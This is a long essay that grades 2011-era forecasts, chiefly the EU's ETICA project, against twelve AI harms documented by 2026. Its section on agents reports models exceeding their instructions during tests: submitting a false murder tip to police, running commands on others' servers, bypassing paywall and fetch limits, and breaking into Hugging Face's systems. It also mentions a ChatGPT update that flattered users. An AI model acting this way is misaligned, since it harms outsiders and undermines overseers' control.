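On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No one has reported harm from this danger yet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before AI did. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods.

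The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. If someone else makes the same discovery before banks and governments have switched, the resulting harm could be one of the largest on the list. For now this is a risk, and a forecast that AI would cause losses by breaking codes has not yet come true.

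### 7. False statements relied on as fact

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 earlier cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Two years earlier a judge in New York had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a list of court decisions about material invented by AI, had recorded well over 500 by the end of 2025.

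Courts provide unusually good evidence of this harm because the other side has a reason to look up every citation and a judge writes down what happened. A patient who follows false medical advice, or an official who copies an invented statistic into a briefing, has no opponent to check it. The court cases prove that the harm occurs, but they are probably a tiny part of it. Bengio and colleagues judged that developers had reduced the rate of such failures, though not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

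### 8. Emotional dependence and self-harm linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company and Google, which agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and several similar ones. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over many months. Neither a settlement nor a complaint establishes a cause, so the claim that chatbots have caused suicides remains an allegation.

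There is much stronger evidence that very many people in distress talk to chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same share would be more than a million people. OpenAI's tests showed that its models sometimes gave undesired answers in such conversations, though later models did so less often. Good answers from a chatbot may have kept some of these people alive, but nobody has counted those cases either.

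Dependence on AI is a slow harm that incident records tend to miss. In a spring 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. Bengio and colleagues found that companion apps had tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them showed signs of increased loneliness and less contact with other people. It isn't clear whether the apps made these users lonelier or whether they used the apps more as they became lonelier.

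### 9. Creative work and personal data taken for training

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic's legal trouble came from the millions of pirated copies it had downloaded and kept. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training AI on the books was fair use, which American law permits without the owner's consent. The copying is proven, but the courts have not settled whether training without permission is unlawful. How much income writers and artists have lost to the resulting models is also in dispute.

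In January 2021, in a smaller case about personal data, the American consumer regulator accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading its customers about face recognition. The company had used some of their pictures to develop that technology. The settlement required it to delete both the photographs of people who had closed their accounts and the algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

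### 10. Harm to workers

Chatbots do much the same work as customer service staff, so job losses are likely there. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, which Klarna said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 the company began hiring people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality.

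The 700 figure is the company's own estimate of the work its software did, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment in the early evidence, but they did see signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Experts probably disagree more about the size of AI's effect on employment than about the size of any other harm.

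The evidence on data labelling is more direct, though it comes from journalists rather than a court. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages of text, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They worked for the outsourcing company Sama, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. The reporters had seen payslips and internal documents, and several workers told them that the reading had left lasting psychological damage.

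### 11. Energy and water use

Ireland has some of the clearest figures because its statistics office publishes how much electricity data centres use. Their share of the country's metered consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the national grid operator stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin for several years. But most of that growth came before ChatGPT and from ordinary cloud computing. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

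Estimates of how much energy and water a single use of AI consumes are disputed. Google calculated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, around five drops. Critics objected that Google had counted the water used to cool its data centres but not the water power stations use to generate the electricity. The estimate also excludes training the model. Nobody seriously disputes that AI uses a great deal of energy, but its share of total energy use and the resulting damage are uncertain.

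### 12. AI agents acting outside their instructions

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a form there saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached a detective, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

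Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others. In the others, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on someone else's server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade a limit on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic explained that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

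A more serious case had occurred that summer, when several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than usual. It called the incident "unprecedented" (*OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, Claims Journal, 2026). In August the company published a technical report, and two independent research firms published their own (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

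In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The incidents of that summer fell short of this, but they show that agents can exceed their instructions and affect outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test.

### What a forecaster would have had to write

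A forecaster who wrote any of the sentences in the table below in 2011 would have scored a mechanism match. A case match on the first harm would also have required a mention of benefit claims or parents of foreign descent. A forecaster could have written the first four sentences by extrapolating from systems that already existed in some form. The seventh was harder because it required imagining a machine that writes fluently about any subject, whether or not what it writes is true.

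| Harm | What the forecaster would have had to write | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | "Software will learn whom to suspect and will single out minorities." | Discrimination proven; AI's share of the damage unclear |
| 2. Face recognition | "Software will identify people from pictures without their knowledge, and will sometimes name the wrong person." | Proven; number of wrongful arrests unknown |
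| 3. Automated driving | "Drivers will trust a car that steers itself and fail to step in when it makes a mistake." | Proven |
| 4. Recommendation systems | "Programs that learn what holds people's attention will show them more of it, even when it harms them." | Proven in an inquest; effect on elections disputed in size |
| 5. Fabricated images | "Anyone will be able to make a realistic fake picture of a real person." | Proven; totals are estimates |
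| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | "Criminals will use software that imitates people or breaks into computers with little human help." | Proven; trend unknown; cryptographic weaknesses a risk without known harm |
| 7. False statements | "Machines will write fluent falsehoods, and people will act on them without checking." | Proven in court; size elsewhere unknown |
| 8. Chatbots | "Troubled people will confide in machines that imitate sympathy, and some will come to harm." | Bad answers proven; role in deaths alleged; extent of dependence disputed |
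| 9. Work and data | "Companies will copy people's work and data in bulk to teach machines, without asking." | Copying proven; lawfulness of training and size of losses disputed |
| 10. Workers | "Software will take over office work, and badly paid people will prepare the examples it learns from." | Low pay documented by journalists; job losses disputed in size |
| 11. Energy and water | "Computing for AI will strain supplies of electricity and water." | Heavy use proven; AI's share disputed |
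| 12. Agents | "Programs that act on people's behalf will go beyond the limits set for them in order to finish a task." | Proven, partly by the companies' own admission; damage small so far |

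## Forecasts drawn from published literature: the ETICA project

ETICA's researchers collected what governments and research institutes had written about coming technologies, then what ethicists had written about those technologies, and asked four groups of specialists to judge the result. In their final report on CORDIS, they called this "a distillation of published views". They predicted the general ways in which technology might hurt people fairly well, but did badly at predicting where the harm would happen and to whom. ETICA's published summaries describe the mechanism of about five of the twelve harms but do not match any of the specific cases.

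### From 27 documents to eleven technologies

The team consisted of philosophers, social scientists and technologists from eight European countries. Stahl (2011), in *What Does the Future Hold?*, explains that they read policy and funding papers, such as national research strategies and EU calls for proposals, because these influence what researchers work on. They also read documents from research institutions, whose staff know what is in their own laboratories. The team assumed that a technology takes 10 to 15 years to go from early research to wide use, so the research of 2009 should show what people would be using in the early 2020s.

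As a trial, steering committee members looked for emerging technologies in three documents. When they compared notes, they realised they needed common rules, so they designed a form that separated technologies from their applications and from artefacts, meaning the actual devices and programs. The form also had space for social impacts, critical issues, capabilities and constraints. Each member then analysed three texts, and colleagues checked the results. They still disagreed about what counted as a technology, and some worked in more detail than others. But they found mostly the same items, and Stahl considered this good enough because the documents repeated one another so much. The team stopped at 27 documents, when further reading produced nothing new.

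Those documents yielded 107 technologies and 70 applications, with a lot of overlap. The researchers merged component technologies into larger ones until about 20 remained. They discussed these among themselves and with unpaid outside experts, and removed items that were really applications, lay outside ICT, or gave no insight into how people would relate to the world. This left 11 technologies.

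That last test came from the team's definition of a technology as a high-level system that could change how people interact with the world and that came with a vision of human beings. Ambient intelligence passed easily, because its promoters imagined people who want constant support from surroundings that adapt to them. A single product would not have passed. The definition made the work manageable, but it excluded many of the products that later did harm. "Intelligent vehicles" was an example on the team's form but did not become one of the eleven technologies. Neither did social networks, although Facebook had more than 300 million users by the end of 2009.

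According to Stahl and Flick, the team also looked for gaps by holding focus groups with technology users, surveying the leaders of development projects and comparing its list with lists from other futures research. Even so, Stahl thought it "very unlikely" that the list was complete.

### From technologies to ethical issues

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands were responsible for finding the ethical issues. If the literature presented something as an ethical issue, they accepted it as one rather than applying an ethical theory of their own.

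The ETICA researchers began with a bibliometric map, a chart of which concepts appear close together in a body of literature, using publications on computer ethics from 2003 onwards. If authors often discussed robots together with responsibility, for example, the two words would be near each other on the map. The researchers used the map to decide what to look for, then reviewed the literature on each technology, turning to neighbouring fields when computer ethicists had written nothing relevant. As far as possible they worked from a technology's defining features, and they considered its applications only when the features produced no results.

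Ethicists had discussed AI, robotics and human-machine symbiosis in depth but had published almost nothing on quantum computing or bioelectronics. Some of the issues raised about robots and emotional machines depended on devices that nobody could yet build, whereas many of those raised about the future internet were existing problems made worse. The Delft researchers and a colleague presented the analysis to 44 people in Tarragona, Spain, in April 2010, according to *Normative issues workshop report* by Heersmink, Timmermans and colleagues.

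Stahl, in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*, lists the main results. Four issues came up again and again: privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. He describes ten more as less obvious and not yet regulated:

- autonomy, freedom and agency
- persuasion or coercion
- responsibility and liability
- whether machines can be ethical
- access to technology and digital divides
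- power
- the effect of technology on how we see human beings
- the meaning of concepts such as emotion and intelligence
- the relation between ethics and law
- cultural differences in views of ethics

A forecaster using only these headings could get theme matches for most of the twelve harms, but no closer matches. Stahl says the list is not comprehensive. It has no entry for discrimination, employment, the environment or false information, though two of these subjects appear in the more detailed summaries.

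### Four evaluations and a ranking

The next step was to decide which technologies most needed attention. ITAS, a German institute for technology assessment, led the work, according to its project page, *ETICA*. Four groups judged the technologies from the viewpoints of law, institutional ethics, gender and technology assessment.

The legal group came from a policy institute in Budapest. *Regulating the future?*, by Szekely, Szabo and Vissy, describes their search of the whole of EU law for 50 terms connected with the technologies, which produced 182 hits. Stahl's summary calls this a review of 182 EU legal documents, which makes the evidence sound broader than it was. Many of the hits were drafts, opinions and final versions of the same text, and some used the terms in another sense. In one, the "autonomous agents" were human beings. Only two hits were binding laws, and neither contained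 any rules on the technologies. The lawyers concluded that EU law hardly addressed the subject.

They also made legal proposals, which were more specific than the rest of the project. They proposed that people should always know whether they are dealing with a human being, such as an official or a call centre employee, or with an intelligent system. Without knowing this, people could not use the rights they already had against automated decisions. They also wanted manufacturers to build an emergency shutdown into advanced robots, and they wanted virtual people and objects that look real to carry a standard marker at all times. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has requirements similar to the first and third proposals, though this doesn't show that lawmakers took the ideas from ETICA.

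For institutional ethics, the philosophers Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg assessed the technologies against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of European and national ethics committees. They looked mainly for conflicts with human dignity. They judged ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics very likely to become ethical issues, and put AI one step lower, with affective computing, bioelectronics and virtual reality.

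The gender group, at the University of Łódź in Poland, reviewed more than 100 publications. The technology assessors wrote a short case study of each technology, estimating how soon it would spread and how much controversy it would cause. They saw their job as separating hype from likely reality, and one of their examples of hype was AI, because it had been through two "winters" after failing to meet exaggerated expectations.

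Experts then discussed the four assessments at a workshop and agreed on a ranking. They placed closely related technologies together.

| Rank | Technology | What the term meant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence | Sensors and computers built into everyday surroundings |
| 2 | Augmented and virtual reality | Computer images laid over the real world or replacing it |
| 3 | Future internet | An internet that also connects objects and gives data a meaning that machines can process |
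| 4 | Robotics, artificial intelligence and affective computing | Machines that act, reason, or recognise and imitate emotions |
| 5 | Neuroelectronics, bioelectronics and human-machine symbiosis | Electronics joined to the brain or body |
| 6 | Cloud computing | Storage and software on a provider's computers instead of one's own |
| 7 | Quantum computing | Computers that use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster |

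In 2026, this ranking looks like a poor forecast of harm. AI tied for fourth, although far more people now use it than virtual reality, which came second and is still used mostly for games. Ambient intelligence has arrived only in part, through phones, speakers and doorbells that people can see and choose to buy.

However, the experts may have ranked the technologies by something other than harm. The final report says the aim was to rank them by the severity of the issues, but Stahl says the criteria were how likely a technology was to come into existence and to raise ethical debate. These can produce very different rankings. Brain implants cause plenty of debate although hardly anyone has one, and a feed of recommended videos can reach hundreds of millions of people before many ethicists discuss it. By Stahl's criteria, AI's place in the middle was reasonable given what people knew in 2011,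 though the experts still underestimated the debate to come.

### ETICA's warnings and the twelve harms

The grades below are for ETICA's published summaries: its final report, Stahl's two papers, the legal paper and the article by Stahl and Flick. The three longer project reports are D1.2, which Ikonen, Kanerva and colleagues (2010) published as *Emerging technologies report*; D2.2, on the ethical issues; and D3.2, on the evaluation. Stahl and Flick give the best short account of D2.2, but they discuss only eight of the eleven technologies, leaving out AI, ambient intelligence and human-machine symbiosis.

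The summaries are therefore not enough to show that ETICA failed to foresee a harm, especially discrimination, which an ethicist would most naturally have discussed under AI or ambient intelligence. "Not found" in the table means only that the harm does not appear in the summaries.

| Harm | What ETICA's researchers warned about | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated decisions | People who do not know that they face a machine cannot use their rights against automated decisions | Theme; discrimination not found |
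| 2. Face recognition | Mobile robots will collect data in new ways, and databases of people's emotions may reach third parties | Theme |
| 3. Automated driving | It may be unclear who is liable for a robot's behaviour, and robots may endanger people | Theme |
| 4. Recommendation systems | Systems that know a person's preferences and emotions may manipulate that person | Mechanism |
| 5. Fabricated images | Users may be unable to tell virtual people and objects from real ones | Theme |
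| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Data may be insecure, and quantum computers may defeat current encryption | Theme |
| 7. False statements | None | Not found |
| 8. Chatbots | People may expect too much of machines that seem to understand emotions, and may become addicted to virtual worlds | Mechanism |
| 9. Work and data | Companies will find new uses for data that people store in the cloud | Mechanism for personal data; theme for creative work |
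| 10. Workers | Robots take over human work and cause unemployment | Mechanism for lost jobs; data labelling not found |
| 11. Energy and water | The future internet will use more energy | Mechanism for energy; water not found |
| 12. AI agents | Robots may get out of control and need an emergency shutdown | Theme |

Five of the twelve harms have a mechanism match, six have only a theme match and one does not appear. Some of the grades are debatable. For example, the lawyers wrote that interfaces which anticipate a person's wishes could lead to "a manipulative world", and the Delft researchers expected emotional machines to change people's behaviour. Both predictions are close to how a recommendation system works, but nobody mentioned harmful content, so a strict grader might allow only a theme match.

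A generous grader might raise two other grades. The lawyers' marker for lifelike virtual people would be useful against deepfakes, but they were thinking of users who lose their bearings in a virtual world. They did not foresee that schoolboys would make fake nudes of their classmates. They also wanted a robot to switch off if it exceeded its original function or created an unlawful situation, but they did not explain why it might do either. The agents of 2026 often exceeded their limits because they were trying to finish a task. With these changes, the number of mechanism matches could range from four to seven.

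The closest match is on personal data. Stahl and Flick call the problem "function creep": once data is in a cloud, it is hard to prevent its use for a different purpose. Everalbum repurposed its customers' photographs in this way a few years later. ETICA's researchers described the mechanism and the type of service, but did not mention training machines or say whose data companies would take.

All five matches come from discussions of technologies other than AI itself. The warnings about manipulation and misplaced trust came mainly from affective computing, and the others from cloud computing, robotics and the future internet. This is partly because of what Stahl and Flick left out, and partly because the researchers treated features that one product now combines as belonging to separate technologies. A chatbot, for example, reasons, responds to feelings, runs in the cloud and stores what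 people tell it.

Stahl came closer to such a product when he combined the features of all eleven technologies. He found that the visions were of machines that people would deal with as naturally as with each other. To be helpful, the machines would need a detailed model of the user's body, thoughts and emotions, and would have to make decisions without being asked. Users would come to rely on them for everyday chores, which would give the technology considerable power over its users. A reader in 2011 would have pictured sensors and implants more than a text box on a phone. But the combined description of why people might become dependent on a machine has held up better than any single entry on the list.

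False alarms are harder to count, because ETICA's researchers often raised questions without predicting anything. They asked, for example, whether robots should have legal rights. In neuroelectronics they discussed "potential crimes", where the authorities might use brain images to identify criminal thoughts and hold people responsible for them. They also thought that people who could enhance their own minds might develop a "God complex". Neither had happened on any notable scale by the end of 2026. Three of the eleven entries on the researchers' list were brain and body technologies, and these account for much of what now looks irrelevant.

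### Cloud and quantum computing

In their final report, the researchers doubted "the true importance" of cloud computing. They argued that it repackaged ideas already several years old and was getting a great deal of attention from the media and policymakers. They asked whether it would spread everywhere or remain limited to certain applications and users, and left the answer to further research. By 2023, about 45% of EU businesses with ten or more employees were paying for cloud services, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Large AI models also run in cloud companies' data centres.

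The doubt was not a firm prediction, but it led the experts to rank cloud computing second to last. Their main mistake was in their reasoning, because an old idea can still change society once it becomes cheap and convenient, and an overhyped technology can still be important. Readers who applied the same reasoning to AI, which had been through two AI winters, would have underestimated it too.

The project's ethicists understood cloud computing quite well. Besides function creep, Stahl and Flick list monopolies, customers who cannot easily leave a provider, and the "problem of the many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible. The project described these problems well but estimated poorly how much they would matter. A policymaker who had time to read only the ranking would have seen the poor estimate and missed the description.

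The researchers did better on quantum computing, which they judged would probably not mature within about ten years. They were right, as quantum computers in 2021 were still experimental and had hardly any practical use. The forecast deserves only modest credit, since most technologies at such an early stage take longer than ten years to mature.

The technology assessors' advice on quantum computing was less sound. They recommended watching the field before choosing topics for ethical or social study, because its uses were so unclear. Yet the Delft researchers had already found one specific concern in the literature, that quantum computers might make current encryption useless and new methods necessary. That problem needed attention before a working machine existed, because someone can copy encrypted messages today and read them years later, and replacing encryption across the internet takes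 a long time. The American standards institute NIST asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the same replacement more urgent, although AI found them without a quantum computer.

### Jobs, energy and equality

Stahl and Flick report the Delft researchers' view that robots were already competing with people for jobs by taking over human work. The lawyers added that robots that care for old or ill people might affect immigration, since immigrants do much of this work in some countries. This was the most specific prediction about workers in the summaries, and it had not come true on any notable scale by the end of 2026. The clearest early signs of falling demand for workers were in writing and similar office work, which the summaries do not mention.

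Stahl and Flick give energy one sentence, which mentions the future internet's "projected increase in energy consumption". This counts as a mechanism match, though the project gave it little emphasis. Capurro and Nagenborg had found that academic work on computer ethics was "very much human-centred", in contrast to the ethics of the European institutions. That may explain the lack of emphasis, since a review of that literature would find few environmental issues to report.

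The gender group's conclusion has aged less well. The group thought AI and five other technologies could make relations between men and women more equal and so improve equality in the labour market "across EU countries and worldwide". It also called for more research on the ethical issues that arise when women and men do not take an equal part in producing ICT. But the summary does not mention that software might learn discrimination from the past.

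Amazon soon had that problem with an experimental program for rating job applicants, which it trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. According to a 2018 Reuters report, the program learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it.

This example does not prove the Łódź group wrong, because the group described only a potential, and nobody has measured AI's overall effect on equality at work. Without the longer reports, we cannot say that ETICA overlooked discrimination. But the optimism still matters for the grade, because readers of the final report would have come away thinking that AI was more likely to reduce inequality between the sexes than to increase it.

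### How the sources shaped the list

Stahl himself wrote one of the sharpest criticisms of the documents that the project relied on. He found that they described people as predictable users with consistent needs, who would recognise what a technology could do for them and welcome it. They hardly mentioned that anyone might reject it. They also presented human emotions and wishes as something a machine could read clearly, although people contradict themselves. Society was mostly a static background that supplied money and rules. Stahl also found unquestioned assumptions that markets would decide which technologies succeeded, and that the technologies would work and do good.

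People who apply for or hand out research money have good reason to write like this, but it makes their documents a poor guide to several of the twelve harms. Fraud and fake nudes come from users who want to hurt others, and the Dutch benefits scandal came from an institution that investigated families because software had flagged them. Someone who imagines only grateful users and a passive society won't foresee either kind of harm. Stahl saw that the technologies offered "numerous possibilities" for misuse and side effects, which the ethical review was supposed to identify.

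The ethical literature had gaps of its own. In *Emerging Technologies*, one of ETICA's first reports, Ikonen, Kanerva and Kouri complained that most research on computer ethics dealt either with existing uses or with questions of special interest, such as implants. They wrote that it lacked a systematic search for the issues that technologies not yet in wide use would raise. The Delft researchers then took most of their issues from the same body of research. A systematic review could organise that research and apply it to new technologies, but could not easily identify a concern that no one had published.

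This helps explain why machine morality and human enhancement take up so much of the list. Philosophers are interested in whether a robot can be responsible for its actions and had written a lot about it, but far fewer had asked how a welfare office would use a risk score. The starting date of the bibliometric map may have added to this imbalance. *Bias in Computer Systems*, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, is the best-known early paper on software that discriminates. It appeared in 1996, seven years before the period the map covered. Later authors cited it, so the Delft researchers may still have come across its argument.

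The decision to analyse general features before uses had the clearest effect. If a technology's defining feature is that it recognises emotions, one can work out that it may invade privacy or manipulate people, but not that lonely teenagers will use it at night. Foreseeing that requires thinking about a product, its customers and the company's reasons for selling it. This order of analysis is probably the main reason ETICA's summaries contain no case match.

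### Brey's objections and the project's defence

In the 2012 paper that introduced his own method, Brey assessed ETICA alongside two other ways of studying emerging technologies. His general objection that such work needs sound forecasting applies to ETICA because, apart from the technology assessors' short case studies, its researchers mostly recorded what others expected and did little to test whether those expectations were realistic.

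Brey proposed that ethicists go beyond general analysis and study a technology at three levels: its general features, the products engineers might make with it, and the ways particular people might use those products. ETICA's researchers had also recorded applications and artefacts, but they merged most of them into the eleven technologies. Keeping the levels separate would have given them a better chance of case matches, but it would also have risked more errors, because uses are harder to predict than features. Nobody has shown that Brey's method gives more accurate results.

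The ETICA researchers had anticipated some of this. In the final report they asked why anyone should pay for such uncertain work when the money could go into developing technology, and answered that a democracy needs some shared understanding of the future. Stahl admitted that critics could call his choice of sources too narrow and said that news media or even fiction would be worth adding, but he defended the two kinds of document as a good account of current research. He wrote that other methods might have produced different results, but that this was not necessarily a problem as long as the futures were plausible, interesting and useful for discussion.

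That standard is too easy to meet, since a plausible list can direct attention to the wrong technologies. The researchers' better defence was that the list was a "snapshot" that would soon be out of date. They thought it "more than likely" that new developments would appear that their method could not have detected, as AI systems that write and make pictures on request later did. They therefore recommended a permanent observatory for the ethics of ICT. As a first step, they moved their descriptions of the technologies and issues into a wiki that others could use.

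## Forecasts from workshops, scenarios and checklists

In 2010 ETICA's researchers gave their technology descriptions to participants in a summer school and asked them to name the ethical issues. This allows a rare comparison of two methods on the same material. The participants mostly thought about particular uses, whereas ETICA's experts had started from general features. Around the same time, other scholars were designing more elaborate ways to work out how a technology might be used, including scenarios, levels of analysis and lists of questions. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, thought much of this kind of work was a waste of attention.

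### The 2010 summer school

ETICA held the event jointly with two more technical groups, the privacy project PrimeLife and the computing federation IFIP. Participants chose which of the eleven technologies to discuss. Stahl and Flick report discussions of eight, and AI was not one of them.

| Technology | Raised mainly by the participants | Raised mainly by ETICA's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Affective computing | People growing used to obsequious robots; game companies using players' emotions to find what is addictive | Manipulation; users expecting too much of machines that seem to understand them |
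| Future internet | Machines deciding in place of people, some of whom "slip through the gaps" | Energy use; intellectual property |
| Cloud computing | Email providers profiling their users; data that nobody can fully delete | Function creep; monopolies; nobody clearly responsible |
| Robotics | Robots trained to kill; soldiers fighting from an office | Unemployment; robots overtaking humans |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Crimes by avatars; children or prisoners kept in virtual worlds | Addiction; violence in games |
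| Quantum computing | Teleportation; data mining | Censorship and freedom of speech |
| Neuroelectronics | Lie detectors; torture; deliberate changes of personality | Punishment for criminal thoughts; a "God complex" |
| Bioelectronics | Immortality; remote control of people | Use on children |

The participants' best ideas came from affective computing. They worried that robots would learn how best to handle people, and that people would get used to the robots' obsequiousness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The forecast is a mechanism match for emotional dependence on chatbots because, although the participants pictured a robot, they described how a machine that learns to please could gain influence over people.

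The participants also thought that game companies might record players' emotions to identify the most addictive parts of a game, or the people most likely to become addicted. Recommendation systems do something similar with clicks and viewing time, without needing to record emotions. The participants' forecast was more specific than the general warning about manipulation from ETICA's experts, because it identified who would manipulate people and what they would gain.

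The participants' discussion of the future internet covered systems that monitor people's health and decide how to respond. Such decisions would be cheaper and faster and might be better, but without proper checks the systems could overlook some people. A lack of proper checks on automated decisions is also how the Australian government came to raise unlawful debts against its citizens, so this counts as a mechanism match for wrongful automated decisions. The match is weak because the participants were apparently thinking of patients whom a system overlooks, whereas the Dutch and Australian systems led authorities to pursue people who had done nothing wrong. Stahl and Flick don't record anyone mentioning discrimination.

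The participants found ETICA's description of cloud computing not entirely accurate, and some evidently knew the business well. They said that email providers might use programs to read messages and profile users for advertising without explaining this properly. Google had been scanning Gmail messages for advertising since 2004 and stopped in 2017. The participants also said that documents and photographs could identify their owner even after a provider had removed the name. These points are a mechanism match for personal data taken for new purposes, though nobody mentioned using the data to train machines.

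Both groups foresaw lock-in to cloud providers, a problem outside the twelve harms. The EU has since addressed it in the Data Act, which has required cloud providers to let customers switch since September 2025. The participants' worries about military robots, also outside the twelve harms, have proved well founded. Drones caused a large share of the casualties in the war that Russia began in Ukraine in 2022, and software guided some of the drones over the last stretch to their targets.

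Only the experts mentioned lost jobs and energy use. The participants' closest concern was that swarms of military robots might damage the environment.

The comparison is imperfect. Each ETICA description already contained a section on critical issues and about five example applications, so the participants had material to work from. Privacy was the theme of the whole summer school, which probably helped them with email and cloud storage. There was also only one workshop, and ETICA's own staff wrote up the answers.

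### Techno-moral scenarios

The participants judged the future by the morals of 2010, but technology can change morals. A paper co-written by van de Poel gives the example of brain death. Once ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to reconsider what counted as death.

In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2011), Boenink and two other Dutch scholars, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding, set out a method for imagining such changes. They thought existing methods concentrated on "hard" impacts, such as those on health and safety, and neglected "soft" ones, such as changes in people's roles, norms and identities. They proposed the techno-moral scenario, a story in which a technology and people's morals change each other.

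Their published example is about nanotechnology in medicine and the rules for experiments on human beings. It is set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Brey describes how they built such a scenario in three steps:

1. They described the technology and the moral beliefs, practices and rules that already applied to it. Medical researchers, for instance, normally need a volunteer's informed consent and the approval of an ethics committee.
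2. They worked out the likely controversy. They listed what the technology's supporters promised, then the objections (it won't work, it violates rights, it is unfair, it makes life worse), then the replies. They took these patterns of argument from past disputes about technology.
3. They judged which settlement of the dispute was most plausible and made it part of the story. In this scenario, advances in molecular medicine lead to several changes in how the Dutch conduct experiments on people.

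The story's timeline runs for another four years, and it isn't about AI, so it can't fairly be graded against the twelve harms. The same scholars' other scenarios were also medical. *Exploring techno-moral change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) imagined the moral consequences of a pill for obesity. The subject was well chosen, since the United States approved the injection Wegovy for weight loss in 2021 and a pill version in December 2025. But choosing a drug that many people want is easier than predicting how it will affect their morals.

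Two of the trio's general suggestions do concern computing: privacy might become a less important principle once personal information was everywhere, and ideas of human responsibility might change once expert systems supported people's decisions. European law has instead strengthened privacy, with stricter rules since 2018 and the large fine for Clearview AI. People's habits fit the privacy suggestion better, since many now tell chatbots things they would once have told only a friend. Judges still hold lawyers responsible for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

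Brey objected that the method predicts which issues people will argue about, and these may not be the ones that matter. The Dutch benefits scandal supports his objection. The tax office's risk system ran for years before it became a public controversy, so an ethicist looking for future controversies could easily have missed it. But a policymaker who has to deal with an argument will want to know about it in advance, whether or not it is sensible.

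### Brey's three levels

In *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, Brey (2012) applied his method, anticipatory technology ethics, to computing. The analyst first asks engineers what the technology is and how it is likely to develop. Engineers know less about future products and uses, so for those the analyst consults existing forecasts and panels that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Brey even allows science fiction as a source of ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible.

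The analyst then turns each value on a checklist into a testable condition and compares each forecast with these conditions. Information privacy, for example, becomes the ability to control who has access to information about oneself, and the analyst asks whether a planned system will leave people with that ability.

Brey's checklist has four parts: harms, rights, justice, and well-being. Its headings include psychological harm, environmental harm, intellectual property, and equal treatment regardless of race or sex. These headings are broad enough that they would cover most of the harms of cars. Each of the twelve harms also fits under at least one heading, so the checklist gets twelve theme matches even when no technology is specified.

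His worked example is more informative. He chose ambient intelligence, the technology that ETICA's experts ranked first, and went through the levels:

- **Technology.** The sensors will be everywhere and mostly out of sight. They will register where people are, what they do and what they say, and people often won't know that a system is collecting or passing on data about them.
- **Artefact.** A device that recognises emotions or infers desires threatens privacy simply by doing what its makers built it to do.
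- **Application.** A device may ask its user to consent to the decisions it makes, but young children and some adults with mental disabilities cannot give informed consent.

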